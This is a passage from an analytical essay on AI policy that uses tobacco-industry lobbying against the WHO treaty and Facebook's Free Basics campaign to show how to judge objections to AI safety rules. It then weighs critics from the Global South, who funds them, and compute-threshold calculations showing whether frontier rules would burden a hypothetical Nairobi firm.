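Whether such a group ever disagrees with its funders is better evidence of control than funding alone, since plenty of independent organisations take company money. Farmers want a higher price for tobacco leaf than manufacturers want to pay, so a growers' association that attacked WHO year after year but rarely complained about leaf prices would be behaving as manufacturers would wish. In this case, the argument that the funders controlled the group rests on instructions that outsiders could not read at the time.

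The companies believed the method worked. At the 1986 Assembly more than twenty delegates from developing countries expressed strong reservations about a tobacco control resolution, but the Assembly adopted it unanimously. In 1992 Malawi and other countries won a resolution that led the UN to create a "focal point" to coordinate its agencies' work on tobacco. The companies hoped this would move the subject away from WHO. A BAT report called the industry's lobbying for the resolution important, "albeit unquantifiable".

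Lobbyists have an incentive to claim credit whatever happens, and the committee treated these claims with caution, saying it could not tell without extensive interviews how far the companies had caused the delegates' actions. The focal point had achieved little when it closed in 1999, and the official who directed WHO's tobacco work in those years told the committee that the focal point had been neither helpful nor hurtful. The papers are therefore much better evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved.

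### What tobacco-growing and other poorer states did

On the whole, poorer countries pushed for a strong tobacco control treaty and rich countries resisted it, the opposite of what would be expected if tobacco control were a rich-country agenda. Grüning, Weishaar and colleagues report in *Tobacco industry attempts to influence and use the German government* that earlier work credits the treaty's strengths to the leadership of developing countries and attributes its weaknesses to intense pressure from a few high-income ones. In that work, the main opponents of a strong text are Germany, Japan and the United States, and one account adds China.

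African states were integral to developing the treaty, according to *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"*. Brazilians chaired the negotiations throughout, first Celso Amorim and then Luiz Felipe de Seixas Corrêa. *Brazil and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* argues that support from an emerging economy helped to counter the industry's claim that this was a "first world issue". Brazil's support was also more informative than most because Brazil grows a lot of tobacco, and its delegate to the 1986 Assembly had expressed reservations on behalf of tobacco workers.

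Some tobacco-growing countries had a large enough stake in the crop to explain their opposition even without lobbying. Zimbabwe, one of the world's largest producers, opposed the creation of the treaty and joined only in December 2014. When *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation* compared Cameroon, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Togo, only Malawi had not joined.

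Malawi is the hardest case to judge. Heatherwick Ntaba, its chief of health services, told the 1988 Assembly that WHO was preoccupied with the diseases of "the affluent North" and would condemn poor communities to deprivation. His family had tobacco interests, and a Philip Morris employee had discussed the economic argument with him in Geneva that January. But Malawi's economy also depended heavily on tobacco. The speech served the interests of his family, his country and the company, so nobody can tell from it which of these interests motivated him.

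In a 1999 report, the World Bank concluded that nearly all countries would lose no jobs overall if tobacco consumption fell, because people would spend the money on other things. The exceptions were a very few agrarian countries that depended heavily on the crop, though the Bank expected even these to keep a large enough market for many years. Ntaba's warning therefore had some basis in Malawi's case, but the industry had much less basis for raising similar fears in Italy or Russia.

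Ntaba also said he wanted WHO to offer the growers an alternative before it went ahead. The treaty that governments adopted fifteen years later includes support for economically viable alternatives to tobacco. His objection described a problem that negotiators could try to solve, whether or not Malawi received enough of that support.

The struggle over the treaty continued after it took effect. *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, draws on thousands of pages of Philip Morris International documents from 2009 to 2016. South-East Asian governments did not all take the same side. At the 2014 treaty conference in Moscow, Vietnam's delegation often took positions that mirrored the company's, and a company executive later reported holding a "debrief lunch" with the delegates. But Nuntavarn Vichit-Vadakan, the Thai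 delegate who chaired one of the conference's committees, said that governments genuinely disagreed on issues such as e-cigarettes and that lobbying would not have determined the outcome.

A company document from 2015 also discusses arranging protests by farmers before the next conference, in Delhi. Farmers did protest there, including outside WHO's offices. The reporters could not establish whether Philip Morris was behind the protests. Even with a leaked plan, someone would have to talk to the farmers to find out.

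### The charge against the philanthropies

Critics of tobacco control accuse its supporters of the same thing, saying that rich foreigners steer policy in poor countries while appearing to speak for local people. *Exposed*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, makes this charge in detail. Its evidence is a 128-page strategy from 2017 that an anonymous source leaked from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American group that receives money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's foundation.

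CEI reports that the campaign's lawyers wrote a Mexican bill to ban e-cigarettes, and that one of the campaign's grantees drafted a Bosnian bill that the health minister approved. It also reports that the campaign and its partners financed a department of Vietnam's finance ministry. CEI concludes that a coordinated network creates what looks like a local consensus.

The charge suits the cigarette companies. CEI wants governments to treat e-cigarettes and heated tobacco more leniently than cigarettes, and Philip Morris has been developing and promoting such products. An analyst should ask who pays for CEI's work on tobacco, as one would ask who paid for the growers' association. But a group that dislikes regulation in general would probably reach this position without being paid to, and CEI's funding would not change the contents of the documents it quotes.

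The charge seems partly right. When foreign lawyers draft a country's laws and a foreign donor pays for work inside its ministries, the donor has influence that the country's voters never gave it. CEI also says that Fudan University in Shanghai received money to document the positive effects of a smoke-free law. Research is less trustworthy when its funder specified the result in advance, whichever side the funder is on.

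The parallel with the growers' association is weaker on secrecy. CEI acknowledges that neither Bloomberg nor its main recipients hide their financial ties, and that a public database covers more than $700 million in tobacco grants. But it argues that the influence becomes hard to see further down the chain of funding, citing a contract that barred a European news outlet from disclosing that Bloomberg money paid for its stories on tobacco. If that account is accurate, the contract involved the same concealment that made the industry's front groups objectionable, and it deserves the same criticism.

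The charge cannot explain why Brazil and many African states supported the treaty, because Bloomberg Philanthropies began its worldwide tobacco programme after governments had adopted the text. Bloomberg's money could explain some of what they did later. CEI lists Uganda among the countries where the campaign's lawyers helped to draft regulations. In 2015 Uganda's parliament passed a strict tobacco law, and Philip Morris sent an executive to tell President Yoweri Museveni that the law would make the country's tobacco uncompetitive. According to a health official who was present, Museveni replied that "Slavery ended a long time ago". He signed the law that September. Outsiders lobbied on both sides, but Museveni appears to have had his own view.

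### Free Basics in India

Free Basics let people with mobile phones use a limited set of websites and services, including Facebook, without paying for data. Facebook offered it in India through the mobile operator Reliance Communications and said the service would bring the internet to people who could not afford it. Critics said it violated net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all online content alike. They feared Facebook would decide which parts of the internet the poorest Indians could see.

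In December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India asked the public whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different online content. A ban would end Facebook's Free Basics. Facebook bought advertisements and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a template message, which praised Free Basics but did not answer the regulator's questions. Well over a million messages arrived. In January 2016 the regulator complained to Facebook that the company was turning a consultation into an orchestrated opinion poll. On 8 February the regulator banned operators from charging different prices for different content, with narrow exceptions, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

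The number of messages is weak evidence of what poor Indians wanted. Facebook could prompt only its existing users, but the service was meant for people with no internet access. Someone who clicked may well have sincerely wanted others to have free access. But Facebook chose the wording and timing of the prompt, and the people who stood to gain or lose most were largely absent from the responses.

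There is less evidence about motive here than for tobacco, because no comparable archive shows what Facebook's executives said to each other about the Indian campaign. The template shows how Facebook organised its support but little about why. Facebook wanted more users, and its managers could have believed that getting more people online was both profitable and good for India. Bate's proposal cannot be read as generously, because the tobacco papers show he wrote that its aim was to divide opponents.

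Facebook's response to other ways of reaching the same goal would have been more informative. For example, an operator can give poor customers a free data allowance to spend on any website, which would not favour Facebook's choice of content. Facebook should have found this nearly as good as Free Basics if it cared mainly about access, and much worse if it cared mainly about its market position. Even this test is imperfect, since Facebook could have preferred Free Basics because it honestly believed that operators would not pay for unrestricted data.

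### Signs that helped and signs that did not

The tobacco companies spoke about malnutrition and farmers' livelihoods, but their requests for a weaker or later treaty were more revealing. Grüning and colleagues found that the industry used "broad" and "flexible" as euphemisms for a convention without binding obligations. In 1999 Simon Millson, who handled the treaty for BAT, suggested calling for an economic impact assessment to delay the treaty's approval while the company prepared stronger arguments. He wanted a Latin American country to propose the assessment and a Western one to second it.

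Outsiders could not have seen Millson's plan, but they could have asked anyone who demanded an assessment which result would lead them to accept the treaty. A government worried about its farmers should have had an answer, such as a fund for growers who switched crops. Without that question, a request for delay is only weak evidence of bad faith, because sincere governments also need time. BAT itself recorded that several governments thought the process was moving too fast, and they may have been right.

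Hidden money was also a useful sign, although it took work to find. Bate's ties to the industry, the growers' association's funding and the payments to supposedly independent critics of WHO all turned out to matter. By 2012 the association's website listed its corporate supporters, so readers no longer needed a court case to identify some of them.

The most damaging kind of evidence was not visible to outsiders. BAT kept questioning WHO's authority to negotiate the treaty after two legal analyses it had commissioned acknowledged that authority. An observer who saw only the public statements would have seen an ordinary legal disagreement.

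The tobacco industry's good works were a poor guide to its motives. The growers' association publicised its members' AIDS programmes in Africa partly to support the claim that WHO had the wrong priorities. BAT helped organise a conference on child labour in tobacco farming, hoping to improve its own reputation and the association's standing at the UN. Even public support for regulation could mislead. Philip Morris presented itself as broadly sympathetic to the treaty while its staff looked for third parties who could "be more aggressive in opposing" it.

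The wording of the objection was no more helpful. Ntaba came from a country that might have suffered and Broughton ran a cigarette company, but they said much the same thing, so the wording has a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the terms of the earlier numerical example. Agreement between a government and a company is also ambiguous. Philip Morris wanted fewer health officials and more finance and trade officials at the treaty's conferences, and the ratio of health to finance delegates fell from more than six to one in 2006 to just over three to one in 2016. But a Philip Morris executive pointed out that finance ministries understand tax and smuggling better than health ministries do, and a government could have reached that conclusion on its own.

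All of these signs come from an industry that people studied because they already suspected it. Nobody has yet checked how often sincere campaigns also ask for delay, hide a donor or borrow a company's research, so for now an analyst should treat the signs only as reasons to investigate a speaker.

Tobacco is also an imperfect guide to AI. Cigarettes bring a poor country jobs and tax revenue but harm the people who smoke them, whereas AI may help people who use it to teach, farm or treat patients. A rule that delays a useful model could therefore cause a kind of loss that tobacco control did not. The harm from smoking was well established by the 1990s, while informed people still disagree about how likely the worst harms from AI are, so people can more easily oppose AI rules in good faith. Finally, every WHO member state could take part in negotiating the tobacco treaty, which was not true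 of many early texts on AI, so the complaint that some countries have no say is stronger for AI.

Few internal papers about AI companies' lobbying are public, and that could take decades to change. The WHO inquiry published the consultant's advice from the Stockholm conference 21 years after he wrote it.

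## Reading a statement for the harm claimed and the remedy sought

Few analysts of AI policy will ever have an archive like the tobacco companies', but they always have the statement itself. They can begin by copying five things from it onto a record sheet:

1. Harm claimed: what the speaker expects to go wrong, and whether AI or a rule about AI would cause it.
2. Who bears it: the people who would suffer, as the speaker describes them.
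3. Rule opposed: the particular law, treaty or pledge, and whether it binds anyone.
4. Remedy sought: a seat, money, a different rule, an exemption, a delay or no rule.
5. Cost or gain to the speaker: what the remedy would mean for the speaker, their employer and whoever pays for their work.

The analyst should fill in the first four entries from the speaker's words before researching the fifth, because knowing who the speaker's donors are can bias how the analyst reads the request. Some entries will stay blank. For example, the analyst should leave the third empty if a speaker complains of "overregulation" without naming a rule.

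The remedy sought is usually the best evidence of what a speaker wants, as it was in the tobacco campaign. Describing a harm to poor people commits the speaker to nothing, but a request might be granted, so the speaker has reason to ask for what they want. People who want protection from AI usually ask for more rules or different ones, but someone who wants to escape a duty must eventually ask for an exemption, a delay or no rule.

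An analyst can check whether the remedy sought would reduce the harm claimed. Suppose a speaker complains that a clinic's translation tool makes dangerous errors in Hausa. Testing the tool in Hausa would reduce that harm. Exempting its developer from reporting incidents would not help patients and would probably make the errors harder to find. If the speaker asks for that exemption, the analyst should ask how it would help patients.

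A request for relief from a rule is not suspect when the relief fits the harm. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes how developing countries challenged the world trade rules on patents during the HIV/AIDS epidemic. The rules required at least 20 years of patent protection, including for medicines, and African governments and others asked for room to put public health first. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that a government could let another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent, and in 2003 they allowed countries without drug factories to import such copies. The governments had sought relief from a binding obligation, but the relief clearly fit the harm because people were dying without medicine that it could make cheaper.

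### What four sets of critics ask for

Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Her *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make biological weapons. Deployment risks depend on where and how people use it, and her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a country where nobody tested it. She cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

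Orembo also argues that many safety rules assume strong institutions. A transparency report protects people only if regulators, courts or journalists act on it, so it may achieve much less where they are weak. She is objecting that the rules do too little. She calls frontier risks a legitimate concern and global coordination on safety necessary. She asks for African languages to be included in international safety tests and for a regional safety institute under the African Union, because 54 separate national institutes would be unrealistic.

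People can disagree about whether a safety institute should handle credit scoring and welfare appeals or leave them to consumer and administrative law, but either answer would mean more oversight. One could argue for leaving them to consumer and administrative law because a safety institute responsible for every bad use of AI might do none of its work well.

The case for less restriction is that developing countries fear "missed use" of AI more than misuse. Gordon LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance on the Global South*, writes that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about weapons, disinformation and loss of control, while poorer countries worry more about missing AI's potential benefits for farming, health and education. Missed use does real harm that is easy to overlook. If a rule keeps a good diagnostic tool out of a district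 hospital for a year, some patients will go undiagnosed, and AI incident databases won't include them.

LaForge, an analyst at the American think tank New America, argues that licensing of models and heavy reporting duties might suit Brussels or Beijing, but in Nairobi or Brasília they could stifle start-ups, slow the adoption of AI and create human rights risks. He wants the concerns of developing countries to have equal weight in global talks. He also proposes a forum to share data and computing power, finance local start-ups and design supervised trials for safety testing.

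He has better evidence about who writes the rules than about what people fear. A review by New America and the Igarapé Institute covered nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7 per cent from Latin America and Africa. But he cites no survey or vote to show that developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about harm from its use, and he says AI is already displacing workers there, which is a harm from use.

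IT for Change, a campaigning organisation in Bengaluru, objects to the summits for the opposite reason. In *AI regulation talk*, a 2026 essay in Bot Populi, it argues that governments abandoned an early idea that the state has a duty to keep people safe from AI, and settled for voluntary promises by companies. It blames this partly on American trade pressure, including demands that India give up its right to tax digital services and to require companies to store data locally. It also doubts that poorer countries can catch up by building their own AI, since Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity.

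As a remedy, the essay calls for a binding global agreement, with a precautionary approach to new AI and "common but differentiated responsibilities". That phrase comes from climate treaties, where it means that all countries have duties but richer ones have heavier duties. The essay overstates its case when it says that the safety frameworks companies promised in Seoul never appeared, because Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published theirs. Its larger complaint still holds, since a company can rewrite its own framework.

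Some researchers from the Global South want strong rules on frontier AI itself. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that AI able to match people at most economically valuable work would do particular damage in poorer countries. Automation could bring offshored jobs back to rich countries. Armed conflicts could become deadlier, repressive governments harder to remove and populations easier to manipulate. Systems trained mostly on Western material could push local cultures aside. Developers could also fail to make such a system pursue human goals, and it could kill very large numbers of people.

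Their most interesting argument is that domestic rules on using a model offer limited protection. If a government bans a model, its citizens can still reach it through a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may well be abroad. Much therefore depends on how companies elsewhere build the model. If that is right, poorer countries need frontier rules more than rich ones do, contrary to the objection that such rules are a rich-country agenda. The researchers recommend expert study groups, national and regional policies, and coalitions that put pressure on developers and Western governments. They are less convincing on whether countries with no leading developer could change a company's plans.

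Joanna Wiaterek, Jared Perlo and Sumaya Nur Adan (2025) make an economic case for the same side in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost the country about 2.4 per cent of its annual GDP, and the Kenyan mobile-money service M-PESA, which spread partly because people trusted its security. Neither example involved frontier AI, so they support investment in secure technology more than any particular rule on frontier AI. The article also puts the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10 per cent of GDP, or $4.12 billion. Those figures cannot both be right, because Africa's GDP runs to trillions of dollars and $4.12 billion is well under 1 per cent of it.

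The sheet for four of these works looks like this.

| Entry | Orembo | LaForge | Bot Populi | Abungu and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm claimed | Failures that frontier tests do not measure | Lost benefits of AI; rules that do not suit local conditions | Powerful companies that answer to nobody | Lost jobs, conflict, repression, manipulation, cultural loss, mass death |
| Who bears it | People in Africa subject to imported systems | Start-ups and potential users in developing countries | People in the Global South | People in the Global South, and possibly everyone |
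| Rule opposed | None | Licensing and heavy reporting duties in developing countries | None; objects to reliance on voluntary pledges | None |
| Remedy sought | African testing and a regional institute | Equal weight in talks; a development forum | A binding treaty with heavier duties for the powerful | Attention to frontier risks in policy; pressure on developers |
| Cost or gain to speaker | Possible work for her employer | Attention for his think tank's proposals | More influence for campaigners | More demand for their research |

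All four would gain a little, as people usually do when they recommend their own line of work. None is asking to be excused from a duty. Only LaForge's proposals would exempt anyone from a rule, and the firms he names are start-ups in developing countries.

### Who pays the critics

For the fifth entry, the analyst should find out who funds a critic and whether the funder would gain from the remedy. Research ICT Africa says its donors include the Canadian and Swedish development agencies, the Open Society Foundation, Mozilla and the Shuttleworth Foundation. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Research ICT Africa* (2021), lists another $2,999,490 for research and surveys on digital inclusion. None of these funders has an obvious interest in freeing AI developers from safety rules, although nearly all the money comes from rich countries.

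Researchers at Loughborough University report that IT for Change receives significant money from corporate philanthropy because Indian law requires companies above an earnings threshold to donate. They found these funding relationships fairly long-term and secure. The funding is slightly awkward for an organisation whose essay attacks corporate philanthropy, but that attack makes it unlikely that corporate donors ordered the essay.

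Safety philanthropies support several of the people who want strong frontier rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommended grants from the donor Jaan Tallinn, including $369,000 for the ILINA Program, the African research group that Cecil Abungu coordinates; $325,000 for the Centre for AI Security and Access, which Wiaterek co-founded; and $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Adan is an affiliate. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Abungu to run a fellowship in Anglophone Africa on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority). Google gives unrestricted money to Brookings, which published the article by Wiaterek and colleagues and disclosed the donation beneath it.

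The 2025 grants cannot have paid for papers that Abungu and his colleagues wrote in 2023 and 2024, though earlier support may have helped. More plausibly, funders affect who gets heard. Manifund's *ilina junior research fellowship* is a fundraising page for stipends that would let talented Africans study existential risk from AI. Donors who take that risk seriously will pay for such work, and foreign readers may then hear more from Africans who share the donors' concern than from those who don't. That is a reason to doubt that these researchers are typical, but it doesn't affect whether a virtual private network can defeat a national ban.

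The same is true of development agencies. Canada's International Development Research Centre helps to fund Orembo's employer. It also funds an African AI safety hub in Cape Town with the British foreign ministry, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. If foreign funding disqualified critics, few would remain on any side. The grants described here are public, unlike the manufacturers' control of the tobacco growers' association, and the record contains no evidence that a donor dictated a conclusion.

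### Where the remedy misleads

A critic who asks for other rules first can be misread as asking for no rules. A lobbyist could quote LaForge against a licensing law in California, but LaForge objected to licensing in Nairobi and Brasília, and he says explicitly that the world should not ignore misuse. Someone who had not read Orembo to the end could use the title in the same way. The analyst should ask whether the critic would accept the frontier rule if the other rules existed too, a question to which Orembo has more or less answered yes.

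"First" can also mean a delay, and the analyst should ask what would end it, as with the impact assessment that BAT wanted. If a ministry says it would accept incident reporting once its regulator has hired ten inspectors, other governments could help it meet that condition.

People who oppose regulation on principle will ask for no rule, and so might a company that wants to avoid a duty. President Milei of Argentina, who rejects pre-emptive regulation in the name of liberty, is probably a principled opponent. The way to check is to see whether the speaker also opposes rules that would benefit their own side, such as subsidies and tariffs that protect domestic firms. Someone who objects only to safety duties may not hold to the principle when it works against their interests.

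An opponent of oversight can instead ask for more regulation than anyone will agree to. For example, a company could call California's law illegitimate and say that only a treaty drafted by all 193 UN members would be fair. The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a treaty, so the company could support it at little risk while arguing that every national law should wait. On the record sheet, the company's request would look much like IT for Change's demand for a binding global agreement.

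When a speaker demands a treaty, the analyst should find out whether they want it in addition to existing rules or as a condition for accepting them. IT for Change calls the EU's AI Act a "silver lining" and regrets the amendments that later weakened it, even though Europeans wrote the law. An organisation that was using the treaty as an excuse to resist oversight would have welcomed those amendments.

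Sincere requests can weaken oversight as well. Abungu, Malonza and Adan warn that governments may come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to development, and might then support looser international rules or relax data protection and labour law to attract developers. The researchers compare this with the claim that cutting carbon emissions would hold back poorer economies. India made that case at the 2015 Paris climate talks, and the resulting agreement calls for economy-wide cuts from developed countries but only encourages developing ones to move towards them. India gained from this, but also had a fair argument about who had caused most of the warming. Recording both facts on a record sheet doesn't establish which of them motivated India's negotiators.

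### Who may speak for the Global South

Research organisations from several continents launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports on the launch and includes a transcript. Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab co-founded the network, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil society groups could find risks that laboratory tests miss. The network plans benchmarks in more languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and studies of AI in health care. It hopes eventually to campaign for Global South concerns in international forums.

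Nobody elected the network to do that. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI mission said his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier, and speakers from Microsoft and the Gates Foundation took part in the launch. The network can still do honest work with such backing. But it intends to evaluate systems of the kind Microsoft sells and India wants to adopt, so in a few years observers can check whether it has published any results that embarrassed either of them.

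Sources differ on which countries belong to the Global South. Abungu counts Singapore as part of it in his 2023 paper but not in his 2024 paper. At the launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international group of AI safety institutes. Singapore is also in that group, so his statement is correct only if Singapore is excluded from the Global South. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Voice and Access in AI* instead uses the term "Global AI Majority", which includes parts of Eastern Europe.

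Governments have the best formal claim to speak for their countries, but they may not share their citizens' priorities, which is one reason to look at public opinion surveys. Researchers can report their findings without speaking for anyone. It therefore helps to separate claims about harm from claims about what a region wants. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a harm: some local languages express a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water", so an AI system might miss an emergency. Any fluent speaker can check this, and the answer doesn't depend on who employs Sibande. If she had said that Africans want a particular treaty, she would have needed different evidence.

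### Calling a sincere critic a pawn

An analyst who looks for strategic arguments will sometimes accuse an honest person of making one. Supporters of frontier rules might dismiss Orembo as useful to the AI industry, and opponents might dismiss Abungu as a mouthpiece for Western philanthropists. The evidence above supports neither charge, and both assume that an African researcher could not have reached a view without outside help.

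No study seems to have measured the harm such dismissals do. Adan comes closest, arguing that excluding countries breeds distrust, and Abungu and colleagues add that it may leave the eventual rules with weak support. The same probably holds for individuals. If a researcher offers safety institutes evidence about failures in African languages and is told that she is helping the industry, she has little reason to bring them the next failure. Her evidence may be hard to replace, because few laboratories test in those languages. She may also find that only companies still invite her to speak, which would make the accusation look true.

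Strategic speakers also gain when critics respond with an insult. A company that calls safety rules a rich-country project can cite the insult as proof. Answering the argument avoids giving the company that proof, and a correct answer works whether the speaker is sincere or strategic.

Answering every objection in good faith takes time, and some speakers may only want delay. A regulator can limit the delay by setting the same deadline for everyone's objections, which does not require it to judge anyone's motives.

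## Working out who would bear the cost of a rule

An analyst testing the claim that a safety rule would hurt poorer countries can start by reading the rule to see who has duties under it. The direct burden falls on those people, who may have to write a report or pay for an audit. The indirect burden falls on their customers who have no duties themselves, through higher prices, later releases or products that are never released. The claim "this law will regulate African start-ups" therefore needs different evidence from the claim "this law will make an American company charge African start-ups more".

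### Where the laws draw the line

Frontier AI laws mostly rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Computation is measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication by a chip.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the lower limit for general-purpose models at roughly 10^23 operations.

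California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Any developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Anyone who says that law burdens poorer countries should be able to point to the definition in it that a company in one of those countries would meet.

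Few developers anywhere are above these thresholds. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations. Their developers were mainly American and Chinese, with Mistral in France the best-known exception, and none was in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The count must have grown since then. Companies announced about two such models a month during 2024, and at that rate there would be more than 60 by late 2026. Any figure is an estimate, because companies seldom disclose how much computation they used.

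### A firm in Nairobi

A hypothetical firm in Nairobi has annual revenue of $2 million. It fine-tunes an open-weight model, training it a little further on the firm's own examples, so that the model can answer small shops' customers in Swahili. The original model has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The firm has 200 million tokens of its own and trains the model on them three times.

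A standard approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The original training therefore took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the firm's fine-tuning takes about 2.5 × 10^20.

Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

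| Line in the law | Threshold | The firm's figure | Threshold divided by the firm's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | 2.5 × 10^20 | about 40,000 |
| EU, modifier becomes a provider | 2.1 × 10^24 operations | 2.5 × 10^20 | about 8,300 |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10^26 operations | 2.5 × 10^20 | about 400,000 |
| California and New York, heaviest duties | $500 million revenue | $2 million | 250 |

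The firm is far below all of these thresholds. Even with the original model's training included, its total would be below 10^25 operations. California counts the original training run when it measures a fine-tuned model, but it treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the state's threshold.

The gap is also large in dollars. Amazon's price for an hour on an H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip, rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026, according to *Is Compute the New Oil?*, on Westenberg's personal blog. If the chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed, the fine-tuning takes about 175 chip-hours and costs $1,045 at the October price. The firm would have to spend nearly $9 million, more than four times its revenue, to pass the EU's threshold for modifiers. A run of 10^25 operations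 would cost roughly $40 million and one of 10^26 roughly $400 million. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) puts the cost of training one large model at $300–400 million, so these estimates are at least roughly the right size.

The firm's supplier may have duties that the firm does not. If the supplier offers its 70-billion-parameter model in Europe, it has the EU's lighter duties. It may also be a large frontier developer in California because of a bigger model, but SB 53 doesn't make its customers frontier developers. If the firm switched to a model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data, the supplier would be over the EU's systemic-risk threshold, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The firm would be no closer to becoming a provider, because both sides of that comparison grow in proportion to the model's size.

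The firm is still subject to other regulation. Kenya's data protection law covers its customers' messages, as Indonesia's would for a similar firm in Jakarta. If it sold the chatbot in Europe, it would have to tell people there that they were talking to a machine. If it used the model there to decide who gets a loan, it would come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which depend on what a system is for and have no compute threshold. A Kenyan exporter of credit-scoring software could therefore complain of a real, direct cost, but that cost would come from a different part of the Act from the one that deals with frontier models.

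### Costs that arrive through a supplier

The easiest indirect burden to imagine is a later release. If a law makes a developer test a model for three more months, the firm in Nairobi gets it three months late, like everyone else. How much this matters depends on how many people would have used the model. Okolo and Raji report that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) adds that by April 2025 about 0.7 per cent of internet users in those countries had adopted ChatGPT, against nearly 25 per cent in high-income countries. Multiplying the two low-income figures suggests that about two people in a thousand had adopted it there. This estimate leaves out other chatbots and people who benefit from AI without using it themselves, such as patients, and use has probably risen since. But middle-income countries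 together produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, so a delay would quickly affect people in Jakarta.

A developer might also withhold a model from a market, and the analyst should ask which one. A company can avoid a European duty by staying out of Europe, but pulling out of Kenya would not reduce its duties in Europe. If it pulls out of Kenya anyway, something other than the European duty must explain the decision.

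Prices could rise as well. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California's heaviest duties could apply to, spends $10 million a year complying with them. It would have to raise prices by 2 per cent to recover all of that from customers. The $10 million is a guess, and a larger developer could spread the cost over more sales. By comparison, Amazon raised its price for the H100 by 15 per cent in about two months, which added $137 to the firm's fine-tuning bill. Westenberg describes a shortage of chips, not a safety rule, with cloud companies buying as many as they can.

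Limits on open-weight models would be more serious. The Nairobi firm has a product only because somebody published a model it could modify. The World Bank thinks developing countries will benefit most from AI by adapting existing models to local conditions, and its examples depend heavily on open models. If a law stopped developers from publishing weights, the firm would have only the models already in circulation, which would gradually fall behind newer ones.

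The laws described above don't do this. California and New York do not forbid anyone to publish weights, and the EU exempts most open-source providers from some paperwork. A duty to manage catastrophic risk could still discourage publication, since a developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have copied. But a restriction limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not cover the firm's 70-billion-parameter model, which used about a sixteenth of that. The World Bank finds that the open share of newly released notable models has been falling since 2020, years before any of these duties took effect, so developers evidently have other reasons to keep their weights private, which companies that campaign for open-weight models seldom discuss.

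The last indirect cost comes from imitation. A parliament may copy a foreign law because the drafting is free, or because donors and trading partners expect something similar. Copying can turn an indirect cost into a direct one, particularly if the parliament drops the threshold. If a country requires a licence for every AI product and has six officials who each need three working weeks per application, they can decide 92 cases in a year of 46 working weeks. If 300 firms apply at once, the last will wait more than three years. LaForge fears this cost when he objects to licensing in Nairobi and Brasília. It comes from the copied law, since no American or European law would have made those firms apply.

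The World Bank shares the concern. The concept note for its report, *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, warns that governments with weaker institutions will struggle to apply rules that must keep pace with fast-changing technology. The finished report advises them to begin with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, and to add flexible rules that avoid unnecessary barriers. This advice makes sense for governments with few staff, but powerful suppliers can drop a voluntary standard when it becomes inconvenient. A government with six officials might do better to rely on the tests that a binding foreign law requires, which would cost it very little.

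### What a slower frontier would cost

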